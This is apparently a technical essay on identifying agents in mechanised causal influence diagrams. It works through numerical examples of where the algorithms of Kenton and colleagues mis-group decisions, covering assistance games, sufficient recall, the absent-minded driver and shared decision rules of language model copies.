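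The clause about passing through another utility excludes some simple cases. The mouse that enjoys the warm square has two utilities, its position and the cheese, and its choice affects the cheese only through its position. The rule therefore draws no line from the choice to the cheese, which leaves the cheese in a cluster with no decision, so the theorem does not apply. Working through the algorithms by hand still gives the right grouping, since the mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanisms of both utilities and both edges are terminal. A modeller can restore the guarantee by adding a separate node for the pleasure of warmth, so that the position is no longer a utility. Koller and Milch avoided the problem by not allowing utility nodes to affect anything else.

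Kenton and colleagues assume that whenever two sets of decisions can be reasoned about independently, they belong to different agents (Assumption 1). Their reason is that if some of an agent's decisions had no connection to the rest, the agent could think about them separately, and no experiment could tell whether another agent was making them. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it is often false for people.

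### One person reported as two agents

A woman owns a bakery and a flat on the other side of town. Each month she sets the price of a loaf and the rent. A loaf costs her £1 to make. At £3 she sells 1,000 loaves for a profit of £2,000, and at £4 she sells 650 for a profit of £1,950. She finds a tenant for the flat 90% of the time at £900, for an expected £810, and 70% of the time at £1,100, for an expected £770. So she charges £3 a loaf and £900 in rent.

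If bread buyers become less sensitive to price, so that she can sell 700 loaves at £4, she makes £2,100 profit at that price, so she raises the price of bread but not the rent. If demand for flats rises, so that she has an 80% chance of finding a tenant at £1,100, she expects £880 and raises the rent but not the price of bread. The terminal edges run from bakery profit to bread price and from rental income to rent. Nothing links the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

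A woman who runs a bakery and rents out property sets her bread price and her rent to maximise bakery profit plus rental income. Her bread price affects only the bakery profit and her rent affects only the rental income, so the best pair of choices is the best bread price together with the best rent. A separate baker and landlord who had never met would therefore respond in exactly the same way.

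The two cases lead to different decisions if the bakery and the flat are connected. Suppose the flat is above the bakery, and tenants dislike the morning queue. At £4 a loaf the shop is quieter, and the flat always finds a tenant at £900. Raising the bread price now costs the bakery £50 but adds £90 to the expected rent. Someone who owns both would raise it, but a baker who doesn't own the flat would not.

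So an experimenter can sometimes find a single owner by giving one payoff a new cause. Assumption 5 doesn't cover this, because it only allows changes to how a variable depends on its existing parents. Hammond and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an intervention may also give a variable new parents. Under that definition, the claim that no experiment could distinguish the two cases holds only for experiments on the graph as drawn. Adding a parent can also be harder in practice, as moving a flat is harder than changing a price.

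Modelling one person as two agents does little harm if the person's decisions are independent, since the model still predicts each decision correctly. The split becomes a problem when someone relies on it. For example, a regulator who treated the bakery and the flat as having unrelated owners would not expect the bread price to change when the decision about the flat changed.

### Agents joined by a chain

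A single decision that serves two goals is enough to cause the opposite error. The table shows an invented system with four decisions and three utilities. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case. The last column comes from applying Algorithm 2 by hand.

| Decision | Responds to U1 | Responds to U2 | Responds to U3 | Agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | yes | no | no | A |
| D2 | yes | yes | no | A |
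| D3 | no | yes | no | A |
| D4 | no | no | yes | B |

Every "yes" is a terminal edge. The algorithm starts with D1 and follows the edge to U1. U1 also shares an edge with D2, D2 with U2, and U2 with D3, so all five nodes get the same colour. D4 and U3 form a separate cluster, so the algorithm reports two agents. It groups D1 and D3 together even though no single goal influences both.

Suppose a sales team that wants revenue (U1) chooses a pitch (D1), and a support team that wants satisfied customers (U2) chooses a refund policy (D3). A manager who wants both sets the budget (D2), and a caterer who runs the canteen and wants its takings (U3) makes decision D4. A pushy pitch brings in revenue of 10 and leaves satisfaction at 2, while an honest pitch brings in 8 and leaves satisfaction at 9. The sales team chooses the pushy pitch because it brings in more revenue. A single agent that wanted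 both revenue and customer satisfaction would choose the honest pitch, because 8 + 9 = 17 is more than 10 + 2 = 12.

The merged graph also predicts the wrong refund policy. Generous refunds add 3 to satisfaction and take 5 from revenue, so the support team gives them, although a single agent would not. Somebody who trusted the merged graph would predict both choices wrongly and miss the conflict between the two teams.

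The algorithm makes this mistake because the grouping step ignores missing edges. The sales team's pitch affects satisfaction, but the team doesn't respond when the value of satisfaction changes. This is good evidence that satisfaction is not the team's goal, but Algorithm 2 doesn't use that evidence. Kenton and colleagues show the merging error with a simpler example, in which a person and a robot share one utility, and hope that later work will improve the colouring.

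Trying to fix this by grouping decisions only when they respond to exactly the same utilities would split up many real agents. For example, if the manager ran the whole firm, including a warehouse whose layout affected only revenue, the layout would respond only to U1, while the budget would respond to both U1 and U2. The stricter rule would count the manager as two agents.

Chains also make the grouping fragile when data are noisy. Suppose ten unrelated agents have one decision and one utility each. A decision could falsely appear to respond to another agent's utility in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. If each has an independent 1% chance of showing up as a false terminal edge, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, and a single false edge merges two agents. A missed edge can split one agent into two. If the manager's response to satisfaction is too weak to detect, the support team separates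 from the other two.

### A player the method misses

Some agents go undetected. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, one player's action affects that player's own utility only through the other player's strategy. Their example is abstract, but a dinner invitation has the same structure.

A guest decides whether to bring red or white wine, and a host decides whether to cook meat or fish. The host gets 2 if the wine suits the food and 0 otherwise. The guest gets 1 for meat and 0 for fish, whatever the wine. The host doesn't see the bottle before cooking but knows what the guest usually brings.

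A guest who always brings red wine will get meat, and one who always brings white wine will get fish, so a guest who prefers meat has a good reason to be known for bringing red. The algorithm can't detect this reason because it holds the host's rule fixed, say at always cooking meat, when it tests whether the guest's rule responds to the guest's tastes. The guest then gets meat whichever wine they bring, so even if the experimenter makes them prefer fish, they have no reason to switch to white.

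No terminal edge reaches the guest's rule, so the algorithm labels the wine and the guest's enjoyment as chance nodes. The host is the only agent in the resulting graph. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is still accurate, because it shows the route from the guest's rule to the host's rule, then to the meal and the guest's enjoyment. Assumptions 2 and 3 rule out a guest who uses this route, but they don't specify which learning systems would learn to use it.

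An experimenter who suspected that a guest was like this could let the host adapt too. If the guest starts to prefer fish and, over several dinners, begins to bring white wine, the guest is pursuing a goal. Algorithm 1 never runs this test, because it always controls every other mechanism.

The algorithm finds no agents if neither player affects their own payoff. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to clear the snow from the other's path, and each gets 5 if their own path is clear. Each decision affects only the other neighbour's payoff. If clearing the snow also takes effort that lowers the clearer's payoff by 1, each decision affects its owner's payoff directly. If an experimenter turned this penalty into a reward, both neighbours would start clearing, and the algorithm would find two agents.

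### Strategic relevance

Algorithm 2 uses the arrows between mechanisms to infer which agent owns each decision. Predicting which arrows an experiment should reveal, given assumed owners, requires a method that Koller and Milch developed to make games easier to solve.

Strategic relevance already determined the arrows between mechanisms in the taxi game. Koller and Milch define a decision D′ as relevant to a decision D if there are two sets of rules that differ only at D′, and some rule for D is optimal with one set but not with the other. In their example, a woman considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her view of the ocean. Bob can call a tree doctor if the tree looks sick. She needs to know whether Bob would call one, because that affects whether the tree will die. Bob doesn't need to know whether she tends to poison trees, because he can see whether his tree is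 sick, and the poison affects its survival only by making it sick.

Even when a player observes an action, the rule behind it can still matter. In a simple card game, also from Koller and Milch, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees the bet but not the card. Suppose the card is high or low with equal probability, and the second player can fold for 0 or call. Calling wins 3 if the card is low and loses 2 if it is high. If the first player always bets, calling has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so the second player should call. If the first player bets only on high cards, calling the same bet always loses 2, so the second player should fold.

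The graphical test for strategic relevance, s-reachability, doesn't require any of these numbers. To test whether V is relevant to a decision D:

1. Find the utilities that belong to D's owner and lie downstream of D. Call them U_D.
2. Give V an extra parent, V̂, which stands for V's mechanism.
3. Suppose that the owner knows D and all of D's parents. Check whether learning about V̂ could still tell the owner anything about U_D.

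V is s-reachable from D if it could. In symbols, V̂ and U_D must not be separated given D and its parents:

V̂ ⊥̸ U_D | D, Pa(D)

Step 3 follows the paths between V̂ and U_D, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks a path if the arrows run through it (X → W → Z) or out of it in both directions (X ← W → Z). A variable where two arrows meet (X → W ← Z) blocks the path unless the owner knows that variable or one downstream of it.

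In the tree example, the path from the woman's rule to Bob's utility runs through the tree's sickness, which Bob knows, so it is blocked. In the card game, the path runs from the betting rule to the bet, back up to the card, and on to the second player's utility. This path is open because the rule and the card both have arrows into the bet, which the second player has seen. Someone who knows the betting rule learns something about the card by seeing the bet.

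Koller and Milch prove that if V is not s-reachable from D, it is not relevant to D, whatever the numbers in the game. If V is s-reachable, it is relevant for some choice of numbers but may not be for the numbers in a given game. They applied this test only to decisions. *Discovering Agents* follows *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* in also applying it to chance and utility nodes, so it covers every mechanism.

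The test also assumes that agents choose well in situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues show that more mechanisms become relevant if agents only need to respond well to what actually happens. For example, if the taxi that sees whether it has met its quota always meets it, its rule for days when it falls short has no effect on how well it does, so any rule is acceptable. A change in how often it meets the quota can then change which rules are acceptable. An experimenter who watches real systems may find arrows for dependences like this, which s-reachability does not predict.

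### Predicting the arrows from assumed owners

Algorithm 3 starts with a game graph, in which decisions and utilities are already assigned to agents. For each decision D, it draws an arrow into D's rule from the mechanism of every variable that is s-reachable from D. It makes the arrow terminal if the variable is a utility of D's owner and some path from D reaches it without passing through another of that owner's utilities.

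A modeller who is unsure which agent makes which decision can therefore draw each possible assignment, work out which arrows it predicts, and run only the experiments on which the predictions differ. For example, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* describes two autonomous taxis that choose in turn whether to wait outside an expensive or a cheap hotel. The rear taxi can see where the lead taxi has stopped, and the taxis earn less if they wait at the same hotel. Different companies operate them, but suppose we didn't know that.

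| Arrow between mechanisms | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Rear taxi's rule → lead taxi's rule | yes | yes |
| Lead taxi's rule → rear taxi's rule | no | no |
| Lead taxi's takings → lead taxi's rule | terminal | terminal |
| Rear taxi's takings → rear taxi's rule | terminal | terminal |
| Rear taxi's takings → lead taxi's rule | no | terminal |
| Lead taxi's takings → rear taxi's rule | no | terminal |

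The predictions differ only in the last two rows. To test the fifth row, suppose a lead taxi alone at a hotel earns 5 if the hotel is expensive and 3 if it is cheap, while a rear taxi alone earns 4 and 3. If they share a hotel, each earns 2 at the expensive one and 1 at the cheap one. The rear taxi does best by going to the hotel where the lead taxi isn't, no matter who owns the rear taxi.

Under separate ownership, the lead taxi chooses the expensive hotel because it earns 5 there and 3 at the cheap one. A single company that owns both taxis also sends the lead taxi to the expensive hotel, because it compares total earnings of 5 + 3 = 8 with 3 + 4 = 7. We therefore couldn't tell who owns the taxis by watching them. Now suppose the rear taxi gets a bigger car and earns 9 instead of 4 when it waits alone at the expensive hotel, but follows the same rule as before. The separately owned lead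 taxi still chooses the expensive hotel because its own earnings haven't changed, while the single company now compares 8 with 3 + 9 = 12 and moves the lead taxi to the cheap hotel.

This takes far less work than testing all the arrows, since ownership depends on only two of them. But the experimenter still needs to choose a change that would give the assumed owner a reason to respond, because otherwise a missing arrow doesn't count against that owner. If the bigger car raised the rear taxi's earnings only from 4 to 4.5, the company would compare 8 with 7.5 and leave the lead taxi where it was.

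The same check can catch mistakes made by Algorithm 2. Kenton and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, Algorithm 2 recovers the game graph from the arrows that Algorithm 3 predicts. They also prove that Algorithm 3 recovers a mechanised graph from Algorithm 2's output, as long as the mechanised graph comes from such a game and every mechanism that responds to another also receives a terminal edge. So if we run Algorithm 3 on the output of Algorithm 2 and the arrows don't match the experiment, at least one assumption is false.

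The merged graph treats the sales and support teams as a single agent that cares about satisfaction. Since the sales team's pitch affects satisfaction, the graph predicts that the team will respond to changes in the value of satisfaction. The experiment found no such response, so the merged graph is wrong. This check would miss the error if the pitch had no effect on satisfaction and refunds had none on revenue, because the merged graph and the true one would then predict the same arrows. For the same reason, the check doesn't help with the baker who is also a landlord or with the dinner guest.

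A mismatch doesn't always mean that the assigned owners are wrong. For the mouse that likes the warm square, Algorithm 3 predicts an ordinary arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule, because the only path to the cheese runs through another utility. The experiment finds a terminal arrow, even though the mouse is a single agent.

The experiment may also find an arrow into something that isn't a decision, such as the recommender system's click predictor. Algorithm 3 never predicts such an arrow, because it draws arrows only into decision rules. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives based on the game graph alone is reliable only if no mechanisms except decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

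## When separate agents share one goal

Algorithm 2 merged the sales and support teams because the manager's budget linked them, even though the teams wanted different things. Kenton and colleagues report a merging failure in which the two agents want the same thing. Their example is the assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a person without knowing what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

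### Two cooks with one score

Suppose a woman and a kitchen robot cook together. She wants soup or salad with equal probability, and the robot doesn't know which. She adds an ingredient (decision H1), the robot adds one (R1), she adds another (H2) and the robot adds the last (R2). Both can see everything in the bowl. Each ingredient suits only one of the dishes, and their shared score is the number of ingredients that suit the dish she wants. They get the best score, 4, if she always adds suitable ingredients and the robot copies her.

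Algorithm 1 lets one decision rule change at a time and holds the others fixed. Suppose we change the score so that it counts unsuitable ingredients. If the robot must keep copying the human, she now starts with an unsuitable ingredient. If she must keep adding suitable ingredients, the robot now adds the opposite of what she added. All four rules respond to the change in the score, so a terminal edge runs from the score to each of them. Algorithm 2 then gives everything the same colour and reports one agent.

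Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct and that the error comes from the colouring. The woman's decisions and the robot's lead to the same utility, so one connected set contains two agents, which violates Assumption 1.

The two cooks look like one because the experimenter holds every other rule fixed. Take any two decisions, D1 and D2, and fix the rule at D2 as π₂. The owner of D1 then picks the rule π₁ with the highest

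EU(π₁, π₂)

This formula includes the payoff but not which agent owns D2. The same π₁ is therefore optimal whether D2 belongs to the same agent or to another agent with the same payoff, as long as both owners break ties the same way.

Other work on MAIDs also takes decisions one at a time. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, call an observation ignorable at a decision if some best rule for that decision doesn't use it. They assume nothing about the rules at other decisions, "even nodes controlled by the same agent". This makes games easier to solve by breaking a large problem into small ones, but it also removes the information that would show which agent controls which decisions.

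No colouring rule could reliably identify the woman and the robot as separate agents, because Algorithm 2 uses only the mechanised graph. A single forgetful cook who remembers which dish to make at the first and third steps, but must rely on the bowl alone at the other two, would produce the same graph. Any colouring rule must therefore give the same number of agents for both kitchens, and will be wrong about one of them.

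### Leaving both rules free

An experimenter could collect different data by letting two rules adapt at the same time. The following experiment, which Kenton and colleagues don't describe, uses invented payoffs and outcomes worked out by hand.

Two components each choose A or B, and neither sees the other's choice. Each gets 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. They have settled on (A, A). The experimenter then permanently lowers the payoff for (A, A) to 0.5 and lets both components adapt.

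A single agent that chooses both rules together compares 0.5 with 1 and moves to (B, B). Two components that adapt separately can stay at (A, A), because while its partner chooses A, each one earns 0.5 by staying and 0 by switching alone. Economists who study teams call such a pair of rules person-by-person optimal, because no member can improve on it alone.

Letting one rule vary while the other stays fixed would not reveal this difference. If the partner must choose A, then A is the better reply both before and after the drop, and the same holds for B, so each component matches its partner whichever agent it belongs to.

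The experimenter can learn more by continuing to lower the payoff and then raising it again:

| Payoff for (A, A) | One joint optimiser | Two components adapting separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at the start | (A, A) | (A, A) |
| lowered to 0.5 | (B, B) | (A, A) |
| lowered to −0.1 | (B, B) | (B, B) |
| raised to 0.5 | (B, B) | (B, B) |
| raised to 2 | (A, A) | (B, B) |

When the payoff for (A, A) falls to −0.1, a component gains by switching alone, because a mismatch gives 0. Its partner then switches too, because matching gives 1. When the payoff for (A, A) returns to 2, neither component switches back, because doing so alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. The separate components now get 1 under the same conditions in which they got 2 at the start.

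If a pair stays at (A, A) after the first drop, it has not chosen its rules jointly. Moving to (B, B) shows that the pair coordinated somehow, but it could still be two agents, since two friends who talked it over would move as one person would. Conversely, a firm that owns both components and collects both payoffs may stay stuck at (A, A) if it leaves each component to a department that adjusts on its own.

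The result also depends on how the components adapt. If engineers retrain both from scratch after the drop, each starts with a partner that chooses at random. Against that partner, A earns 0.25 on average and B earns 0.5, so both learn B and end up where a joint optimiser would, even though they were trained separately. After the drop, B is the better choice whenever the partner chooses it more than a third of the time. The experimenter therefore needs components that start at (A, A) and keep learning, but don't try B so often that they push each other over that threshold.

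Leaving both rules free also takes the experimenter outside the formal setting of *Discovering Agents*, which assumes that its models always have exactly one solution. After the drop, both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues allow several solutions and ask questions about all of them at once, such as whether a change raises an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. After the drop, a single owner of both rules chooses (B, B) in every equilibrium, while two owners choose it in only some.

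### Giving each agent its own payoff

The woman and the robot are easier to identify as separate agents if their payoffs can differ. In the assistance game they cannot, because the robot's payoff is defined as hers. In a real kitchen, her payoff would be whether she enjoys the meal, and the robot's would depend on a number its software receives, perhaps a rating she taps on a screen. The two would normally agree, but an engineer could change how the software turns ratings into reward without changing what she likes to eat.

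The graph then has two utility nodes, with an arrow from her enjoyment to the robot's reward. Suppose the engineer reverses the reward so that low ratings earn more. The robot starts adding the wrong ingredients. With the robot's rule held fixed, the woman cooks as before. If the experimenter instead makes the reward ignore the ratings and then changes her tastes, she cooks differently, but the robot has no reason to change its behavior. So the terminal edges run from her enjoyment to her two rules, and from the reward to the robot's two rules. Algorithm 2 finds two clusters and reports two agents. Assumption 1 holds again, so Theorem 1's guarantee applies if the other four assumptions also hold.

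The experimenter still has to fix the partner's rule during these tests. Suppose the components that choose A or B each have their own payoff, with the original values of 2, 1 and 0. If the experimenter gives the owner of D2 a payoff of 5 whenever D2 is B, D2 switches to B. D1 follows, because its payoff is now 1 for matching and 0 for staying at A. Both decisions change although only one payoff did, so an experimenter who left both rules free might report one agent. If the experimenter holds D2 at A, D1 stays at A too.

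As with the two hotel taxis, the change must also be one that a single owner would respond to. Suppose D2 is fixed at A, and D2's payoff when D1 is B rises from 0 to 5. Someone who owned both payoffs would choose B at D1, because B gives 0 + 5 = 5 and A gives 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who owned only D1's payoff would stay at A, which gives 2 instead of 0.

All this requires two payoffs that can vary separately. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who both care how many bicycles there are in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. They argue that giving each agent a utility node would be a mistake, because the link between the nodes would be logical rather than causal, and nobody could change one without changing the other. They define a utility as a function of the variables in the graph rather than as a node. The two agents are easy to tell apart because they push in opposite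 directions. Two agents who both wanted more bicycles would present the same problem as the woman and the robot.

### Testing sufficient recall

Kenton and colleagues suggest, in a single sentence, fixing this with some condition involving sufficient recall. An agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules don't depend on one another in a circle. To check this, we keep only the agent's decision rules and the arrows between them in the mechanised graph, and look for a loop. The check needs no further experiments, and Fox and colleagues point out that a computer can do it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the graph. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, call the same property solubility, and describe it as always being able to choose an optimal rule for a decision without knowing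 which rules governed the earlier ones.

A small example shows how two agents can fail the condition. A scout sees whether a bridge is open, which it is half the time, and shows a red or green lamp (D1). A driver who sees only the lamp takes the bridge or the tunnel (D2). Each earns 1 if the driver takes the bridge when it is open or the tunnel when the bridge is closed, and 0 otherwise.

The driver should take the bridge on green if the scout shows green for open, and on red if the scout shows red for open. The scout should show whichever colour the driver takes to mean open. Because each one's best rule depends on the other's, a single agent who made both decisions would lack sufficient recall. A grouping step that required sufficient recall would therefore not merge the scout and driver, and would report two agents.

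If the driver can see the bridge as well as the lamp, the driver's best rule is to decide by looking at the bridge, whatever the colours mean, so it no longer depends on the scout's rule. The scout's rule still depends on the driver's, because if the driver followed the lamp anyway, the scout would need to show the right colour. Only one arrow remains between their rules, so the circle is gone and the same two people now pass the test for being one agent.

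The condition does well on the kitchen game. Applying s-reachability by hand to the four decisions gives these circles:

- H1 and R1. The robot reads her first ingredient as a clue to the dish, so each rule depends on the other.
- H1 and R2, for the same reason, since the robot still has her first ingredient to go by.
- H2 and R2, because her second ingredient is also a clue.

There is no circle between R1 and H2, because she knows the dish and can see what the robot added, so its rule at R1 makes no difference to her at H2. There is also no circle between her two decisions or between the robot's two. H1 can't share a group with R1 or R2, and R2 can't share one with H2, so the only way to sort the four decisions into two groups is to put hers in one and the robot's in the other.

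To get this answer, the grouping step must also use as few groups as possible. Otherwise it could put each decision in its own group, where no circle can arise, and the result would be four agents. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this.

If the woman tells the robot at the start which dish she wants, its rules no longer depend on hers. All the circles disappear, and the smallest number of groups falls from two to one, even though the kitchen still contains one woman and one robot.

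### One forgetful person and one well-informed team

Sufficient recall is a condition on what each decision-maker knows, so a single person can fail it. In the bridge example, the scout and the driver could be the same woman. She checks the bridge in the morning and leaves a coloured note on the dashboard. By evening she has forgotten what she saw and has only the note. The graph is the same as with two people, and the repaired grouping step would report two agents.

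Forgetting doesn't always have this effect. Van Merwijk and colleagues show that an agent who remembers every earlier decision and observation always passes, but they also give a graph in which the agent forgets past decisions and still passes. Suppose a man orders firewood in the autumn and decides each winter evening how much to burn. He has forgotten how much he ordered, but he can see the woodpile, and nothing else about the order still matters. His evening rule doesn't depend on his ordering rule, so there is no circle.

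Fox and colleagues argue that assuming perfect or even sufficient recall is often unreasonable. Their examples of where the assumption fails are agents with limited reasoning, teams that communicate badly, and policies without memory. Building the assumption into the grouping step would rule out forgetful agents by definition. If the grouping step finds a circle, we can't tell from the graph whether there are two agents or one that forgets.

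The opposite error is to mistake a team that shares everything for one agent. Suppose two engineers run a power station together, see the same gauges, watch each other's actions and receive the same bonus. There is no cycle between their decision rules, so they look like one agent.

For many purposes that error is harmless. If there is no circle, we can order the decisions so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules before it. We then choose the best rule for the last decision, then for the one before it, and so on back to the first. No joint plan can beat the result, because we could swap these rules into any other plan one by one, from last to first, without ever lowering the payoff. So two separate agents with the same payoff, each choosing well in every situation, do exactly as well as a single owner. Ownership would matter only if their payoffs differed.

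The condition and the experiment with both rules free can therefore give different answers. This table applies both to the game with payoffs for (A, A) and (B, B), in several invented arrangements:

| Who chooses | Groups under sufficient recall | After (A, A) drops to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two strangers, neither seeing the other's choice | two | can stay at (A, A) |
| Two friends who agree on a plan, then choose unseen | two | (B, B) |
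| One person who plans ahead, then forgets the first choice | two | (B, B) |
| Two strangers, one of whom sees the other's choice first | one | (B, B) |

In the last row, the stranger who chooses second does best by matching the first one's choice. The first can count on that, compares 0.5 with 1, and chooses B, so the two coordinate without talking to each other or having a common owner.

### Bridge partners as one player

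Game theorists have long treated a team as one player in some models and one player as a team in others. In bridge, North and South score together, but neither sees the other's cards. Game theorists often model the partnership as a single player with imperfect recall, who looks at North's hand, makes a bid, forgets the hand, and then looks at South's. Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper on information in games did the reverse, describing a player who acts through agents, one for each set of positions the player can't tell apart. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a thesis on what players remember, also interprets a player as a team with one agent at each such set.

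Because the translation works in both directions, the cards, rules and scores can't determine the number of players. The partners' preparation also matters. Regular partners agree beforehand what each bid means, for instance whether two clubs describes the clubs in the hand or just shows that the hand is strong. A single player in both seats would have that agreement automatically, but two strangers might not. In the bridge-crossing example, a scout and a driver with matching codes always earn 1, and a pair with opposite codes always earn 0. If each picks a code at random, they earn 0.5 on average.

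The thesis identifies a condition on what a player forgets, which it calls A-loss. A player who meets this condition can choose a whole plan at the start and do as well as one who remembers everything. Otherwise, planning in advance can't always make up for the forgetting.

Fox and colleagues show the value of such a plan with Bob, a forgetful man who plays matching pennies against Alice. Bob has to submit his move, heads or tails, in advance and confirm it on the day, when he can't remember what he submitted. If the two moves differ, he loses automatically. Suppose the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If Bob tosses a fair coin for each move, his moves agree half the time and he wins half of those games, so he wins a quarter of all games and expects 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If he tosses one coin at the start and sticks to the plan it gives him, his moves always agree, so he wins half the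 games and expects 0.

Two brothers, one submitting the move and the other confirming it, could do the same if they tossed the coin together beforehand. Someone who watched many games could tell from how often the moves agreed whether the randomness was shared, but not whether one person or two had made them. Fox and colleagues represent the single toss as an extra decision node whose value determines the whole plan and is available to every later decision. They also apply imperfect recall to teams whose members share a goal but can't fully communicate.

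An experimenter who can find and measure such a plan can detect coordination by the ordinary method. In the game with payoffs for (A, A) and (B, B), suppose two friends settle on a plan and each carries out part of it. The experimenter makes both friends follow whatever plan they settle on and lowers the payoff for (A, A) to 0.5. The plan changes to (B, B), so Algorithm 1 draws a terminal edge from the payoff to the rule that picks the plan. Two strangers have no plan to include as a variable. Algorithm 2 would still report one agent in both cases, because the strangers' rules also respond to the payoff they share.

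### Later work on groups

No published work appears to have repaired the colouring step. The closest work is by Jørgensen and colleagues, who say that earlier formal definitions cover individual agents but not collective ones. They treat a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which the group acts jointly and rationally towards a goal, correctly predicts what the group does.

By that standard, the two friends who move to (B, B) form a collective agent with the shared payoff as its goal. The two strangers who stay at (A, A) do not, because a model with one agent predicts that they will move. Sharing a goal is therefore not enough to form a collective agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that it may not be necessary either. The groups they say people might see as unified include some whose members have different goals, such as a market of buyers and sellers, or flowering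 plants and the insects that pollinate them.

This test defines what it means for a group to act as one, but it doesn't determine how many agents the group contains. The friends can be a collective agent and two people at once. Whether a group passes the test also depends on what counts as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best responses, in which each agent does as well as it can given what the others do, and they report a group that isn't a collective agent by that standard but is by another.

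They point out that the choice may matter especially for AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters. Two strangers at (A, A) are right to think that switching alone earns nothing. But if two copies of one program each know that the other will make the same choice, they could ignore the mismatched outcomes, compare 0.5 for (A, A) with 1 for (B, B), and both choose B without communicating.

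## When several decisions come from one decision rule

Two copies of one program share a decision rule as well as a goal. Much AI software works this way. A company might call a language model to draft a reply to a customer, then call the same model again to decide whether to send it. The graphs so far give each decision its own rule, so they can't show that the same model makes both decisions.

### The absent-minded driver

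Fox and colleagues draw a shared rule as one mechanism node with arrows to several decisions. They call an agent with such a node absent-minded, because it can't remember whether it has already made a decision. Forgetful Bob from the matching pennies game knew he had submitted a move and had only forgotten which one, so he could use a different rule on the day.

Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the same possible observations. An agent with perfect recall is therefore never absent-minded, since it always observes more at a later decision than at an earlier one.

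The standard example comes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver on a highway passes two exits. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and taking neither is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he exits with probability p at any junction he meets, his expected utility is

EU(p) = p × 0 + (1 − p)p × 4 + (1 − p)² × 1 = (1 − p)(1 + 3p)

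This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 2/3 × 2 = 4/3.

A plan fixed in advance does worse. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1. Tossing a coin at home to choose between those two plans earns between 0 and 1 on average. Driving past the first exit and taking the second would earn 4, but he can't carry out that plan because he can't tell the junctions apart.

The driver also has no reason to abandon p = 1/3 once he is on the road. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two trips in three, so 3/5 of the junctions he meets are first ones. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 2 on average at a first junction, because he may still take the second exit, and 1 at a second junction. Its overall average is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well.

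*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with three junctions where only the third exit has a reward, which is 6. Every fixed plan earns nothing, but exiting with probability 1/3 at each junction earns 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/9 on average.

### Separate draws and a shared draw

Randomising helps the driver only because he makes an independent random choice at each junction. In the mechanised graph, each arrow from a rule to a decision represents one such choice. Fox and colleagues prove that an agent who isn't absent-minded never gains from randomising this way, because some fixed plan always does at least as well.

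The same distinction applies to copies of a model. A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies, and the software around it picks one. If two calls receive the same prompt and use fresh random numbers, they are separate draws. If the software always picks the most likely words, or reuses the same random numbers, the calls should return the same reply, which amounts to one shared draw.

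Whether a shared random draw or separate draws work better depends on the task. Suppose two copies each choose A or B, with the same prompt and no way to tell which copy is which. A shared draw makes them choose the same option, so it always succeeds if they get a reward of 1 for matching and always fails if they get it for differing. When the reward is for differing, separate draws in which each copy chooses A with probability p succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

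*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies this second game and describes a known remedy. Each copy generates a random string of bits and broadcasts it, and the copies take roles in the order of their strings. With ten bits each, the strings match once in 1,024 tries on average.

Two agents that draw independently from the same distribution can differ more often when they have more options, but only up to a limit. *Theory of Scene* (2026) considers two such agents that each pick one of eight targets. The chance that they pick the same target is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/8, so they pick different targets at most 7/8 of the time. This bound holds for any model, shared prompt and amount of randomness. The agents can pick the same target every time if the distribution puts all its probability on one target.

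The difficulty disappears if signposts number the junctions, because the driver can then use one rule, "continue at 1, exit at 2", and earn 4. Likewise, one model can act differently in two calls if the prompts differ. Sharing a rule therefore restricts the copies only where their inputs are the same.

Some developers want an agent to get the same inputs in different situations. Tewolde and colleagues mention testing an AI agent in simulation to find out whether it will behave in the real world, where it later acts without knowing what it did in the simulation. If the simulation is realistic enough, the agent is in the driver's position and can't tell which situation it is in, as the testers intend.

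### Why the 2022 method needs changing

Kenton and colleagues require a separate mechanism for each ordinary variable, which rules out a shared rule. Their tests vary one rule while holding the others fixed. This is impossible when two decisions share a rule, because changing the rule for one decision also changes it for the other.

Treating the driver as if he had two rules gives the wrong answer. The best rules would be to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, so the graph would predict a payoff of 4. The real driver can't average more than 4/3.

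An experimenter could replace the model at one call with a fixed instruction. For example, suppose a barrier forces the driver past the first exit, and he learns about the barrier. He then exits whenever he has the choice and earns 4. But this system contains two rules, one set by the barrier and one used by the driver, so the experiment shows how he would behave if he controlled only one junction.

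One could instead give Algorithm 1 a graph with a single node for the shared rule. Its error check would pass, since each decision still has exactly one mechanism, but a problem arises when it labels terminal edges. In the delivery robot example, suppose the two junctions look the same to the robot and it uses one rule at both.

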